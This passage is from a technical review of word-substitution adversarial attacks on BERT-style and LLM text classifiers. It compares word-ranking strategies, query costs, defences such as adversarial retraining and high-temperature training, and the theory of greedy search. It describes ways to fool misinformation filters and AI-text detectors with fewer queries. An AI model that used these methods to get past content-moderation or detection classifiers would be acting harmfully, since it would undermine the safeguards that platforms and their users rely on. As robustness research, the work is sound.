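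| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 91.5% → 6.6% | 93.8% → 7.8% | 95.2% → 8.6% | 93.4% → 6.6% |
| MR | 85.6% → 3.9% | 88.7% → 6.8% | 90.7% → 9.9% | 87.2% → 5.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 84.4% → 2.3% | 87.0% → 6.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 87.0% → 4.8% |
| SciTail (entailment) | 92.8% → 44.5% | 93.6% → 42.8% | 95.5% → 47.0% | 94.5% → 45.0% |

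On the first three datasets, newer models did little better than BERT. The largest improvement was DeBERTa's six-point lead on MR, where it still lost about nine in ten of its correct answers. Size alone didn't help much either. BGE-M3 has five times as many parameters as BERT but kept only 1.3 points more accuracy on MR.

These figures can be compared with one another but not with the 2019 results, because the training runs differed and TextAttack's looser checks on short texts make its version of the attack stronger. On MR, BERT scored 3.9% in Wang and Lin's test, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 11.5%. DeBERTa's 9.9% is higher than BERT's score in the same test, though lower than the 2019 figure.

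Papers also define the success rate differently. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successful TextFooler attacks by all test texts, including those the model already misclassified. By that formula, the 2019 success rate for BERT on MR would be 74.5% instead of 86.6%.

The exception is SciTail, where every model kept over 40% accuracy. Wang and Lin don't explain why, but it may be because SciTail's sentences come from science questions, and many technical terms have no near-synonym. The results for TextBugger, which can also misspell words, fit this explanation. It cut BERT's accuracy to 32.2% on SciTail, lower than TextFooler did, although TextFooler was the stronger attack on the other three datasets.

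The labels may also affect how far accuracy falls. SciTail has only two, entailment and neutral. Replacing a word can easily stop a hypothesis from following from its premise, but can rarely make an unrelated hypothesis follow. If the attack flipped most entailment pairs and few neutral ones, the model would still classify about half the pairs correctly, which is close to what happened. SNLI has a third label, so an attacker can also shift the prediction for a neutral pair towards contradiction.

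RoBERTa held up even better on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. Its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 58.0% on SIQA, which asks about social situations, and from 59.9% to 48.2% on CSQA. The attack succeeded less than a fifth of the time. It used only 12 to 16 queries per question, so it probably had few words or few acceptable substitutes to try. That shortage may explain the low success rate more than the model's robustness does.

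BERT's after-attack accuracy also varies between datasets with similar tasks. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 26.0% on one dataset. Fine-tuning BERT on another dataset first gave little protection, with after-attack accuracy of 26.0% or 29.0% depending on which dataset was used.

### Large language models as classifiers

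Wang and Lin left generative models out of their benchmark because they thought it would be misleading to report robustness for a model with poor starting accuracy. In preliminary tests, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion) classified unaltered texts less accurately than the smaller models.

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), Przybyła and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and two large models fine-tuned as classifiers, the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks in which a platform might want to filter content: recognising news from highly partisan sources, propaganda, false claims and rumours. They attacked between 400 and 416 texts for each task.

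BODEGA scores each altered text by multiplying three numbers. The first is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. The second measures similarity of meaning, and the third measures how few characters changed:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed} \times \text{meaning similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

An attack that changes the label with a meaning similarity of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.9 scores 0.72. A failed attack scores zero. This measure is stricter than a success rate because an attack that fools the classifier by rewriting half the text scores low.

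Przybyła and colleagues report that the large models were often more vulnerable than the smaller ones, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure is the largest gap across all the attacks they tried, so it isn't a measurement of TextFooler or PWWS alone. With about 400 texts per task, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about five points. Still, the results are good evidence against assuming that a classifier with twenty or sixty times as many parameters as BERT will resist word swaps better.

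The combined score also makes it harder to tell why a model's BODEGA score is higher. Attacks may fool the model more often, or they may need fewer edits to fool it. Both are signs of weakness, but only the first would lower after-attack accuracy.

So far, the main change since BERT is higher accuracy on unaltered texts. The attacks used to test classifiers have changed even less. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* and Wang and Lin both say they use older attacks partly because TextAttack has few or none from after 2021. A 2025 result for TextFooler thus shows how accurate a newer model is under a 2019 attack, and a stronger search might lower that accuracy further.

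### Retraining on the altered texts

An obvious defence is to add altered texts to the training data with their original labels. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the MR and SNLI training sets, added the texts that had fooled BERT, retrained it and repeated the attack. BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, so it was still easy to fool. The attack also had to change more words, with the perturbation rate on MR rising from 16.7% to 21.0%.

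Morris and colleagues repeated the MR experiment and found no significant improvement. They attacked 9,595 training reviews, which produced 7,382 successful altered texts. They then added these texts to the training data and fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs (passes through the data). They trained five models this way, with different random seeds, and five more on the original data for comparison. On average, the two groups were about equally robust. The extra texts slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews.

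The original gain of 7.2 points is too large to come from the choice of test reviews alone, since the margin of error on that difference is about three points. But that margin doesn't include the variation from retraining the models. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between seeds, and even between epochs of one training run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each version of the data and happened to see an increase. I find the five-seed result more convincing for MR, though it doesn't settle what happens on SNLI.

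Ren and colleagues added up to 4,000 IMDB reviews altered by PWWS to a WordCNN's training data, and reported that its accuracy improved on both ordinary and altered texts. They don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained network. If they reused texts that had fooled the original network, their test was easier than the one Jin and colleagues ran, because an attacker would search for the retrained network's own weaknesses.

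*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested retraining on a different task, detecting AI-generated writing, with ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT. The model was trained on both original and altered texts. Under synonym replacement, its AUROC was 0.962, meaning it ranked a random AI-generated text above a random human-written one 96.2% of the time. But when the test mixed several kinds of word-level change and at most 1% of human-written texts could be flagged by mistake, the detector caught 53.3% of the AI-generated ones. Neither number can be converted into after-attack accuracy, so they don't show how ModernBERT would do against TextFooler.

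### Training methods that don't need altered texts

Other defences change the training procedure. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT shift the word embeddings slightly to increase the model's loss, then train the model to give the right answer anyway. Label smoothing trains the model towards, say, 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%. Wang and Lin compared these defences with their own method, TTSO++, which trains the model at a high "temperature". The figures are accuracies on MR after a TextFooler attack.

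| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| PGD | 12.9% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| FreeLB | 6.7% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| TAVAT | 8.3% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Label smoothing | 13.6% | 20.8% | 17.5% |
| TTSO++ | 38.1% | 43.4% | 49.4% |

PGD more than tripled BERT's after-attack accuracy but lowered DeBERTa's. This resembles the retraining results, where a gain in one experiment disappeared in another. PGD also made training RoBERTa 6 times slower on SST2 and 10 times slower on MRPC. Label smoothing helped all three models and added little training time.

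TTSO++ did far better than anything else, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. It divides the model's raw output scores by about 10 before turning them into probabilities during training. For a two-label task, let $g$ be the gap between the raw scores of the correct and incorrect labels, and $T$ the temperature. The correct label's probability is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

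To reach $p = 0.99$ with $T = 10$, the model needs a gap of about 46. If it then answers queries at the ordinary temperature of 1, the same gap gives a probability within about $10^{-20}$ of 1, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. If deleting a word reduces the gap to 22, the probability still rounds to exactly 1. The deletion score is therefore zero for that word and for almost every other word, so the attacker has no useful ranking.

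Wang and Lin cite Raina and colleagues, who used the term "illusion of robustness" for cases where a model's extreme confidence disrupts an attack's search, and they present high-temperature training as a remedy. But they ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings, which don't correct for extreme confidence. If they did run their models at a temperature of 1, some of the improvement could be the same illusion.

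An attacker could easily check this if the service returned unrounded probabilities for both labels. The incorrect label's probability is tiny, but a computer can store $10^{-20}$ without rounding it to zero. Taking the logarithm of that probability recovers the gap, and therefore the effect of deleting each word.

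## What the ranking costs and what it buys

If the classifier returns the same rounded probability after every deletion, the attacker cannot usefully rank the words and must visit them in some other order. How much this weakens the attack depends on how much the ranking normally helps. Scoring the words takes queries, so it is only worth doing if it saves more queries later, reduces the number of changed words, or makes the attack succeed on more texts.

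### Counting queries

For example, a review might have 20 words, with ten allowed substitutes for each, and its label might flip after four swaps. The totals below exclude the single query for the original text.

| Search | Scoring words | Trying substitutes | Checking the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, then replace | 20 | 4 × 10 = 40 | included | 60 |
| PWWS as published | 20 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 4 | 224 |
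| Full greedy search | none | 200 + 190 + 180 + 170 = 740 | included | 740 |

Full greedy search, as in Kuleshov and colleagues' attack, tries every substitute for every unchanged word before each swap, then makes the most damaging one. It might therefore need only three swaps where a ranking attack needs four, but three rounds would still take 570 queries. TextAttack's version of PWWS would take 20 + 200 + 40 = 260 queries, because it chooses its substitutes again during the attack.

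For a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, an attack that succeeds after $k$ swaps takes

$$\text{ranking: } W + kT \qquad \text{PWWS: } W + WT + k \qquad \text{greedy: } kT\left(W - \tfrac{k-1}{2}\right)$$

Since $k$ can't exceed $W$, the query counts for rank-then-replace and PWWS grow at most in proportion to $W \times T$, while the count for greedy search can grow with $W^2 \times T$. For a 200-word review that needed 40 swaps, rank-then-replace would take 600 queries, PWWS 2,240 and greedy search 72,200. But greedy search only takes this many queries if longer texts need more swaps. If four swaps were still enough, it would take 7,940, about 11 times as many as for the short review.

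### Random order with the same number of changes

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's ranking by picking the words to replace at random instead. They kept the replacement stage and the perturbation rate the same and attacked BERT again.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy, ranked | After-attack accuracy, random | Success rate, ranked | Success rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
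| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 20.6% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 14.2% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 95.5% | 33.8% |

The TextFooler paper concludes that the attack is ineffective without the ranking. That is a fair reading of these figures, but holding the perturbation rate fixed makes the test very hard for random order. The attack could change only about three words in an MR review and one or two in an SNLI hypothesis, so each wrong pick used up much of the limit.

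Jin and colleagues also don't explain how they matched the two rates. The 16.7% for MR is an average, so the ranked attack could exceed it on a difficult review. If the random attack had to stop at 16.7% on every review, it faced a limit that the ranked attack didn't.

### Random order with no such limit

Yoo and colleagues ran a different test, in which the attack could keep replacing words until it succeeded or had tried them all. They wanted to compare search methods fairly, so they gave every method the same substitutes and constraints. They repeated the comparison in three search spaces:

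- Counter-fitted embeddings, with a word similarity and a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing BERT's representations of their words.
- HowNet, a Chinese and English database that breaks the meanings of words into basic units, with a BERTScore of at least 0.9.
- WordNet, with a similarity of at least 0.9 according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.

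In all three spaces, the substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack did not change stop words or change any word more than once. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR reviews, and BERT alone on 1,000 SNLI pairs.

The five orders they tested all use the same replacement stage, which picks the most damaging substitute for each word in the current text. They also ran full greedy search and beam search. Beam search works like greedy search but keeps the best few altered texts after each round (eight here) and tries further swaps in all of them.

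Each cell for BERT on Yelp gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Unknown token | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
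| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |

The results for BERT on the two datasets with short texts are:

| Search | MR, embeddings | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet | SNLI, embeddings | SNLI, HowNet | SNLI, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) | 18.3% (5) | 82.6% (30) | 46.2% (11) |
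| Gradient | 19.8% (14) | 56.6% (46) | 53.4% (24) | 18.8% (5) | 68.4% (25) | 46.9% (10) |
| Deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) | 18.5% (22) | 84.8% (47) | 46.7% (30) |
| Unknown token | 17.8% (28) | 53.6% (58) | 55.6% (40) | 19.3% (22) | 85.1% (47) | 47.3% (30) |
| PWWS | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) | 19.8% (26) | 86.9% (116) | 49.1% (42) |
| Full greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) | 19.8% (7) | 87.3% (77) | 49.6% (19) |
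| Beam search | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) | 20.1% (18) | 89.4% (125) | 52.6% (49) |

Random order did surprisingly well. On Yelp, the unknown-token ranking beat it by only 3.3 points with embeddings and 1.4 points with WordNet, but by 20 points with HowNet. The LSTM results follow the same pattern. The ranking beat random order in all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, but outside HowNet never by more than 3.3 points.

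Random order also took fewer queries on average per successful attack in all 15 combinations, because it doesn't score the words first. The averages overstate its efficiency a little, since they leave out failed attacks and the ranked attack succeeded on more texts, presumably including harder ones. When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries per text, ranking by deletion or unknown token beat random order at all but the smallest limits.

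Ranking words badly can work less well than attacking them in random order. With HowNet substitutes on SNLI, the attack succeeded on 68.4% of pairs when it ordered words by gradient size and on 82.6% when it ordered them randomly. Yoo and colleagues don't explain this result.

Ranking words only once takes fewer queries than full greedy search but succeeds less often. On Yelp, full greedy search had a success rate 0.9 to 7.9 percentage points higher than the unknown-token ranking, but used 4 to 11 times as many queries. On MR with HowNet, its success rate was 25 points higher, and it used less than four times as many queries.

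Yoo and colleagues are critical of PWWS, which took more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations and had a success rate about 1.5 points lower on average. I think their criticism is too harsh for long texts. All eight cases are on MR or SNLI. On Yelp, PWWS took about a quarter to half as many queries as greedy search, and it clearly beat the two rankings that need fewer queries. The benchmark's version of PWWS also takes more queries than the published one.

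### What the ranking saves

The two tests measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether order matters. Suppose a 20-word review changes label only once the attack has replaced four particular words, and the other sixteen have no effect. With a perfect ranking, the attack needs four swaps. With random order and a limit of four swaps, it has a 1 in 4,845 chance of picking the right words. With random order and no limit, it always succeeds, but on average it has to go through 16.8 of the 20 words to reach the last of the four. By Jin and colleagues' method, the ranking would account for almost all of the attack's success, and by Yoo and colleagues' method, for none.

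The benchmark's figures on changed words support this explanation. They show the share of words each search method changed in Yelp reviews when attacking BERT, counting only texts on which every method succeeded.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.18% | 7.46% | 11.16% |
| Unknown token | 6.48% | 4.73% | 9.02% |
| PWWS | 4.36% | 3.11% | 6.10% |
| Full greedy | 3.41% | 2.52% | 4.76% |

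Random order changed 24% to 58% more words than the unknown-token ranking. The extra changes also made the text less natural. With WordNet substitutes, random order raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) by 124.8%, compared with 92.1% for the unknown-token ranking. The ranking is still far from ideal, since full greedy search reached the same result with about half as many changes.

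A ranking also saves queries if words have enough substitutes. In the example with four decisive words, random order would take 168 queries on average (16.8 words with 10 substitutes each), while the ranked attack takes 60. With one substitute per word, random order would take about 17 queries and the ranked attack 24. Yoo and colleagues' thresholds of 0.9 left few substitutes for most words, which probably explains why random order needed fewer queries in their tests.

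Random order can still try every word, so it is less clear why it fails more often with HowNet. One likely reason is the BERTScore limit. Yoo and colleagues compare the altered text with the original, so every unnecessary swap brings the text closer to the limit. By the time the attack reaches the important words, the limit may rule out the substitutes that would have flipped the label. HowNet offers many substitutes, so the attack can make many unnecessary swaps. With embeddings, few words have any acceptable substitute, and the attack may rarely get near the limit.

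This would make the HowNet test a milder form of Jin and colleagues' test, with a limit on similarity instead of on changed words. Yoo and colleagues didn't check this, but the results on MR are consistent with it. With HowNet, full greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of reviews and the unknown-token ranking on only 53.6%, as one would expect if even the ranked attack reached the similarity limit by making weak swaps.

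Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) also tried replacing words in random order against BERT, in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. They used WordNet synonyms, a part-of-speech check and no limit on the number of words changed. On IMDB, random order succeeded on 90.5% of reviews and changed 13.3% of the words, while their own ranking succeeded on 96.4% and changed 7.5%. The ranking therefore raised the success rate by about six percentage points and nearly halved the share of words changed, using 563 queries per attack instead of 508.

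### Replacing words in reading order

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with several simpler attacks that use the same WordNet synonyms. One picks synonyms at random. Another replaces each word with its most damaging synonym, working from left to right, and a third does the same in order of saliency. These are the results for the WordCNN on IMDB, where its accuracy was 86.55% before any attack.

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words replaced |
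|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.36% | 22.01% |
| Best synonyms, reading order | 10.00% | 15.06% |
| Best synonyms, saliency order | 9.64% | 14.38% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 3.81% |

Choosing the right synonym caused most of the drop in accuracy. Once the attack did that, ordering the words by saliency was hardly better than taking them in reading order, which needs no scoring. PWWS lowered accuracy by another four points and replaced about a quarter as many words. This agrees with the PWWS formula, in which saliency has little weight.

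The reduction in replaced words is unusually large in this case. On the other five classifiers, PWWS replaced between 5% and 28% fewer words than reading order did. On the IMDB LSTM, for example, it replaced 3.38% of words instead of 4.34%. Saliency order was slightly less effective than reading order on that model, leaving accuracy at 3.93% instead of 3.57%. But PWWS left accuracy lower than both on all six classifiers, with the largest difference, about ten points, on Yahoo! Answers.

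An attack that works in reading order may reach important words earlier than one that works in random order, because reviewers often state their opinion in the title or first sentence. Ren and colleagues didn't test the best synonyms in random order, so we can't tell how much reading order helped.

### Why scoring doesn't pay on very short texts

On SNLI with embeddings, full greedy search took 7 queries per successful attack and the unknown-token ranking took 22. Greedy search needs more queries under the formulas above, which assume that every word has $T$ substitutes, but under strict constraints most words have none.

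Let $S$ be the number of allowed substitutes in the whole text. The first round of greedy search takes $S$ queries, and scoring takes $W$. If a sentence pair has 22 words but only six allowed swaps, the attacker can try every swap in six queries, while scoring would take 22 queries before testing any. Short texts also tend to need only one or two swaps, so greedy search has few rounds to repeat and ranking saves no queries.

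With more substitutes, ranking again takes fewer queries than greedy search, even on short texts. On SNLI with HowNet, the unknown-token ranking took 47 queries and greedy search took 77. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for texts longer than a few sentences. An attacker could choose more precisely by first counting the allowed swaps, which takes no queries.

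### How much a cheaper ranking could save

Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 1,134 queries per review on IMDB, 215 of them to score the words, and 166 on MR, 20 of them for scoring. An attacker who could get the same ranking without any queries would save less than a fifth of the total on either dataset. The possible saving is larger when the attack succeeds quickly. Against the WordCNN on IMDB, scoring took 215 of 524 queries, or 41%.

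Any further reduction in queries has to come from a better word order in the ranking, which lets the attack stop sooner. A ranking that needs fewer queries for scoring but orders the words worse can lose that entire reduction, because the attack then tries substitutes for more words.

### Searching by halves

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes a method that avoids scoring every word. It queries the target model with the first half of the text removed, then with the second half removed. It keeps the half whose removal caused the larger fall in probability, splits that half again, and repeats until one word is left. This takes about $2\log_2 W$ queries, or 15 to 16 for a review of 215 words. The method also stores the measured probabilities, so it can find the next word without starting again.

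In their test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, the search by halves took 17.2 queries on average to find one word and 57.0 to find ten, whereas scoring every word took 230.6. The advantage is smaller on short texts. On AG's News, finding ten words took 35.9 queries and scoring every word took 39.5. For the 20-word review, their formula gives an upper estimate of about 23 queries to find four words, more than the 20 needed to score every word. If the attack needs every word in the text, the search by halves takes nearly twice as many queries as scoring each word.

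The search by halves also orders the words quite differently. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the ten words it found did not include the one with the highest deletion score. The words it found instead aren't necessarily worse targets, but removing a hundred words at once reveals little about any one of them. In full attacks on Yelp reviews, the method used 32% fewer queries and was five points less effective.

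Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) try to recover that loss in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. The best version of their method removes one sentence at a time to find the most influential one. If the sentence is longer than a tenth of the text, the method keeps splitting it. It then scores the remaining words one by one.

On IMDB, this cut the queries needed for a successful attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by 15%, from 425 with plain scoring to 362. The attack succeeded on 98% of reviews instead of 99% and changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. Belde and colleagues claim reductions of up to 25.82% and illustrate them with a fall from 484 to 362, but the 484 is for BinarySelect, which needed more queries than plain scoring in this test.

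The results on newer models are mixed. The same method took about as many queries as plain scoring against DeBERTa (302 versus 303) and more against Llama 3 (454 versus 430), but it cut the queries against GPT-2 from 593 to 443. These results don't clearly show that splitting the text helps more against larger models.

### Attention and hashing

The ranking that Maheshwary and colleagues compared with random order is a cheaper substitute for the one in PWWS. Like PWWS, it depends on the effect of actual synonyms, but it tests only a sample of them:

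```
run the text through an attention model on the attacker's computer
save the weight α it gives each word
for each word:
    make one altered text for each allowed synonym
    turn each altered text into a sentence vector
    sort the vectors into buckets by their hash
    query the target model with one random text from each bucket
    save the largest fall in the true label's probability as P
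sort the words by α × P, highest first
```

The attention model is a separate classifier that learns how much weight to give each word. Maheshwary and colleagues trained it on Yelp reviews when they attacked an IMDB classifier, and on IMDB reviews when they attacked a Yelp classifier. It scores the whole text in one pass without querying the target model.

The hash is a short code that is likely to be the same for similar vectors. The attacker draws five random vectors and records, for each one, whether its dot product with the sentence vector is negative. This gives a code of five bits. Two sentence vectors at an angle $\theta$ (in radians) share all five bits with probability

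$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^5$$

which is about 75% for an angle of 10 degrees. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times and keeps the result with the fewest buckets. If the ten synonyms of each word fall into three buckets, ranking the 20-word review takes 60 queries, compared with 220 for PWWS.

Maheshwary and colleagues assume that altered texts in the same bucket affect the target model almost equally. This is a strange assumption for an adversarial attack, which only works because the model sometimes treats similar texts very differently. A random sample from a bucket can easily miss the most damaging synonym. But the ranking only has to put the words in roughly the right order, and the replacement stage still tries every synonym.

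With PWWS's synonyms, their method cut the queries for BERT on IMDB from 1,584 to 563. The success rate fell slightly, from 97.5% to 96.4%, and the share of changed words rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. With TextFooler's synonyms, it cut the queries from 1,130 to 750, changed fewer words (6.9% instead of 9.0%) and succeeded almost as often. That reduction of 380 queries is more than TextFooler uses to score an average review, so part of it must come from replacing words in a better order.

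The reduction was much smaller on short texts, from 113 to 100 queries on MultiNLI with TextFooler's synonyms. The 75% average reduction the paper highlights includes two kinds of search that use far more queries. One of them, particle swarm optimization, took over 81,000 queries per IMDB review.

### Scores from another model

*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the target model. It trains two networks together on labelled texts from a similar domain, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on film reviews. The first network, the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text. The second predicts the label from those words alone, so the selector learns to pick the words that best indicate the label. The attacker then discards the second network and ranks the words of a new text by the selector's scores. The replacement stage follows TextFooler.

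| Target model and dataset | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Explain2Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| BERT, MR | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 444.0 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

After-attack accuracy was nearly the same for both methods. Dropping the scoring stage should have saved about 215 queries on IMDB, but the attack on BERT saved only 107. Presumably, the attack used the other half to test substitutes for words that TextFooler would have left until later. On MR, these extra tests cancelled the entire saving of 20 queries. The borrowed ranking also made the attack change more words in every case, as one would expect from a less accurate order.

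Hossam and colleagues also report the number of queries per changed word, which fell from 52.5 to 39.7 for BERT on IMDB. This measure makes the method look better than it is, because changing more words lowers the ratio. If the attack had still changed 18.7 words, the ratio would have been 46.7.

A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), trains the selector on the target model's predictions instead of labels from another dataset. On most datasets, this made the attack more successful and reduced the number of queries. However, the attacker must first query the target model for those predictions, so the method makes more sense for attacking thousands of texts than just one.

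Researchers are still interested in using other models as a source of information. *SEP-Attack* (2026) proposes a transfer-based attack on the grounds that even successful query-based attacks send too many queries to be practical against real services. It is easier to use another model to rank words than to produce finished adversarial texts. TextFooler's altered IMDB reviews rarely fooled a second model, but a substitute model can still identify "superb" as an important word even if the two models react differently to its synonyms.

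### Scoring each word once

An attacker with many texts can also reuse scores. With deletion, the attacker has to score a word such as "superb" again in every review that contains it. The attacker can instead give the target model "superb" between a few mask tokens, with no other words, and save the probabilities it returns. The word's score in any later review is then the saved probability of that review's true label.

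If word scores are reused across texts, the number of scoring queries depends on how many different words the texts contain. Scoring 1,000 reviews of 215 words each by deletion takes 215,000 queries. If those reviews contain 15,000 different words, reusing scores takes 15,000 queries. For a single review, the saving would be small.

A saved score ignores the rest of the sentence, so "brilliant" can score as praise even in "anything but brilliant." DeepWordBug's tail score can have the same problem. The method probably works best where a word indicates the same label in most texts, as is often the case in news topic classification.

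### Spending more on the ranking

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) ranks words with LIME, which masks many words at once and took far more queries than ordinary probability-based scores. Against BERT-like classifiers, LIME gave better results than those scores on two tasks, recognising highly partisan news and checking facts. It can detect some words that matter only in combination with others, which deletion scores miss. On short texts, an attacker willing to send that many queries could instead run full greedy search and measure the effect of each swap directly.

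## Why one greedy pass is often enough

A ranking attack tests only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of word swaps in a text. How close it gets to the best one depends on how the effects of the individual swaps combine.

### When the effects add up

In the simplest case, each swap lowers the true label's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other words. This is true of a two-label classifier that computes its log-odds by adding up one weight per word. Suppose the true label's log-odds start at 2.0 (a probability of 0.88) and the label flips when they fall below zero.

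| Word | Fall from its best substitute | Log-odds after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| gritty | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| honest | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| drama | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| story | 0.2 | not needed |

Flipping the label takes three swaps, because the two largest drops in score add up to only 1.7. Swapping the words with the largest drops first gives the largest total drop for any number of swaps, so it flips the label in the fewest swaps. The worst order also flips the label, but only after swapping all four words.

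The attacker has to sort words by the effect of swapping them. PWWS nearly does this, though saliency also has a small influence on its order. TextFooler sorts by deletion score, so it can make unnecessary swaps even here.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) show in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that assuming the model's output changes linearly with the word embeddings leads to this additive problem. The gradient then gives the size of the fall from each swap, and the best set of swaps is easy to compute. But the assumption fits neural networks poorly, as their experiments, described below, show.

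### Diminishing returns

Greedy search can still do well when swaps interact, provided that no swap becomes more useful after other words have changed. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, for every set $A$ contained in a set $B$ and every word $i$ outside $B$,

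$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \geq f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B)$$

For example, changing "superb" might add 0.5 to the wrong label's score in the original text, but only 0.3 after "brilliant" has changed. Under submodularity, changing "superb" can't add more after "brilliant" has changed than it would have added in the original text.

Greedy search adds the word with the largest gain at each step. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that it achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain if $f$ is submodular and monotone and the only restriction is a maximum number of words, $m$. Monotone means that adding words to the set never lowers the value of $f$. This is always true here, because the attacker can leave any word in $S$ unchanged.

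The proof follows the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Adding all $m$ words of the best set would close the gap. With diminishing returns, at least one of those words must close $1/m$ of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $m$ steps, the remaining share of the gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m < \frac{1}{e}$$

Suppose the best four swaps would raise the wrong label's score by 3.0, and the label flips after a rise of 2.5. Four greedy swaps guarantee a rise of only 2.05, so an attack limited to four might fail, but seven guarantee 2.60, which is enough to flip the label. If returns diminish and there is no limit on changes, a greedy attacker is more likely to change too many words than to fail.

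The guarantee applies to full greedy search, not to search that follows a fixed ranking. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best combination of substitutes for the chosen words, whereas ordinary greedy search never changes a substitute it has already chosen. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

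### The networks in Lei and colleagues' proofs

Lei and colleagues claim that $f$ is submodular for two simplified networks. One is a WordCNN without dropout or a softmax layer. Its filter windows must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and no substitute may lower any filter's response.

The proof relies on the network keeping only the highest response of each filter. If that response is 0.5, a swap that produces 0.9 raises it by 0.4, but by only 0.2 if an earlier swap has raised it to 0.7. Adding up the filters' responses with non-negative weights preserves these diminishing returns.

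This argument works if each word has one substitute, but it can fail when words have more than one, and Lei and colleagues state the theorem for any number of substitutes. Suppose three filters each have an output weight of 1 and do not respond to the original words.

| Substitute | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1, option A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word 1, option B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
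| Word 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only word 1, the best score is 2, with option A. Changing word 3 as well adds nothing. But if word 2 has also changed, changing word 3 raises the score from 2 to 3, because the attacker can now switch word 1 to option B. Word 3 therefore adds more after word 2 has changed, which violates submodularity. The published proof is wrong because it equates the difference between two maximum scores with the maximum of the differences.

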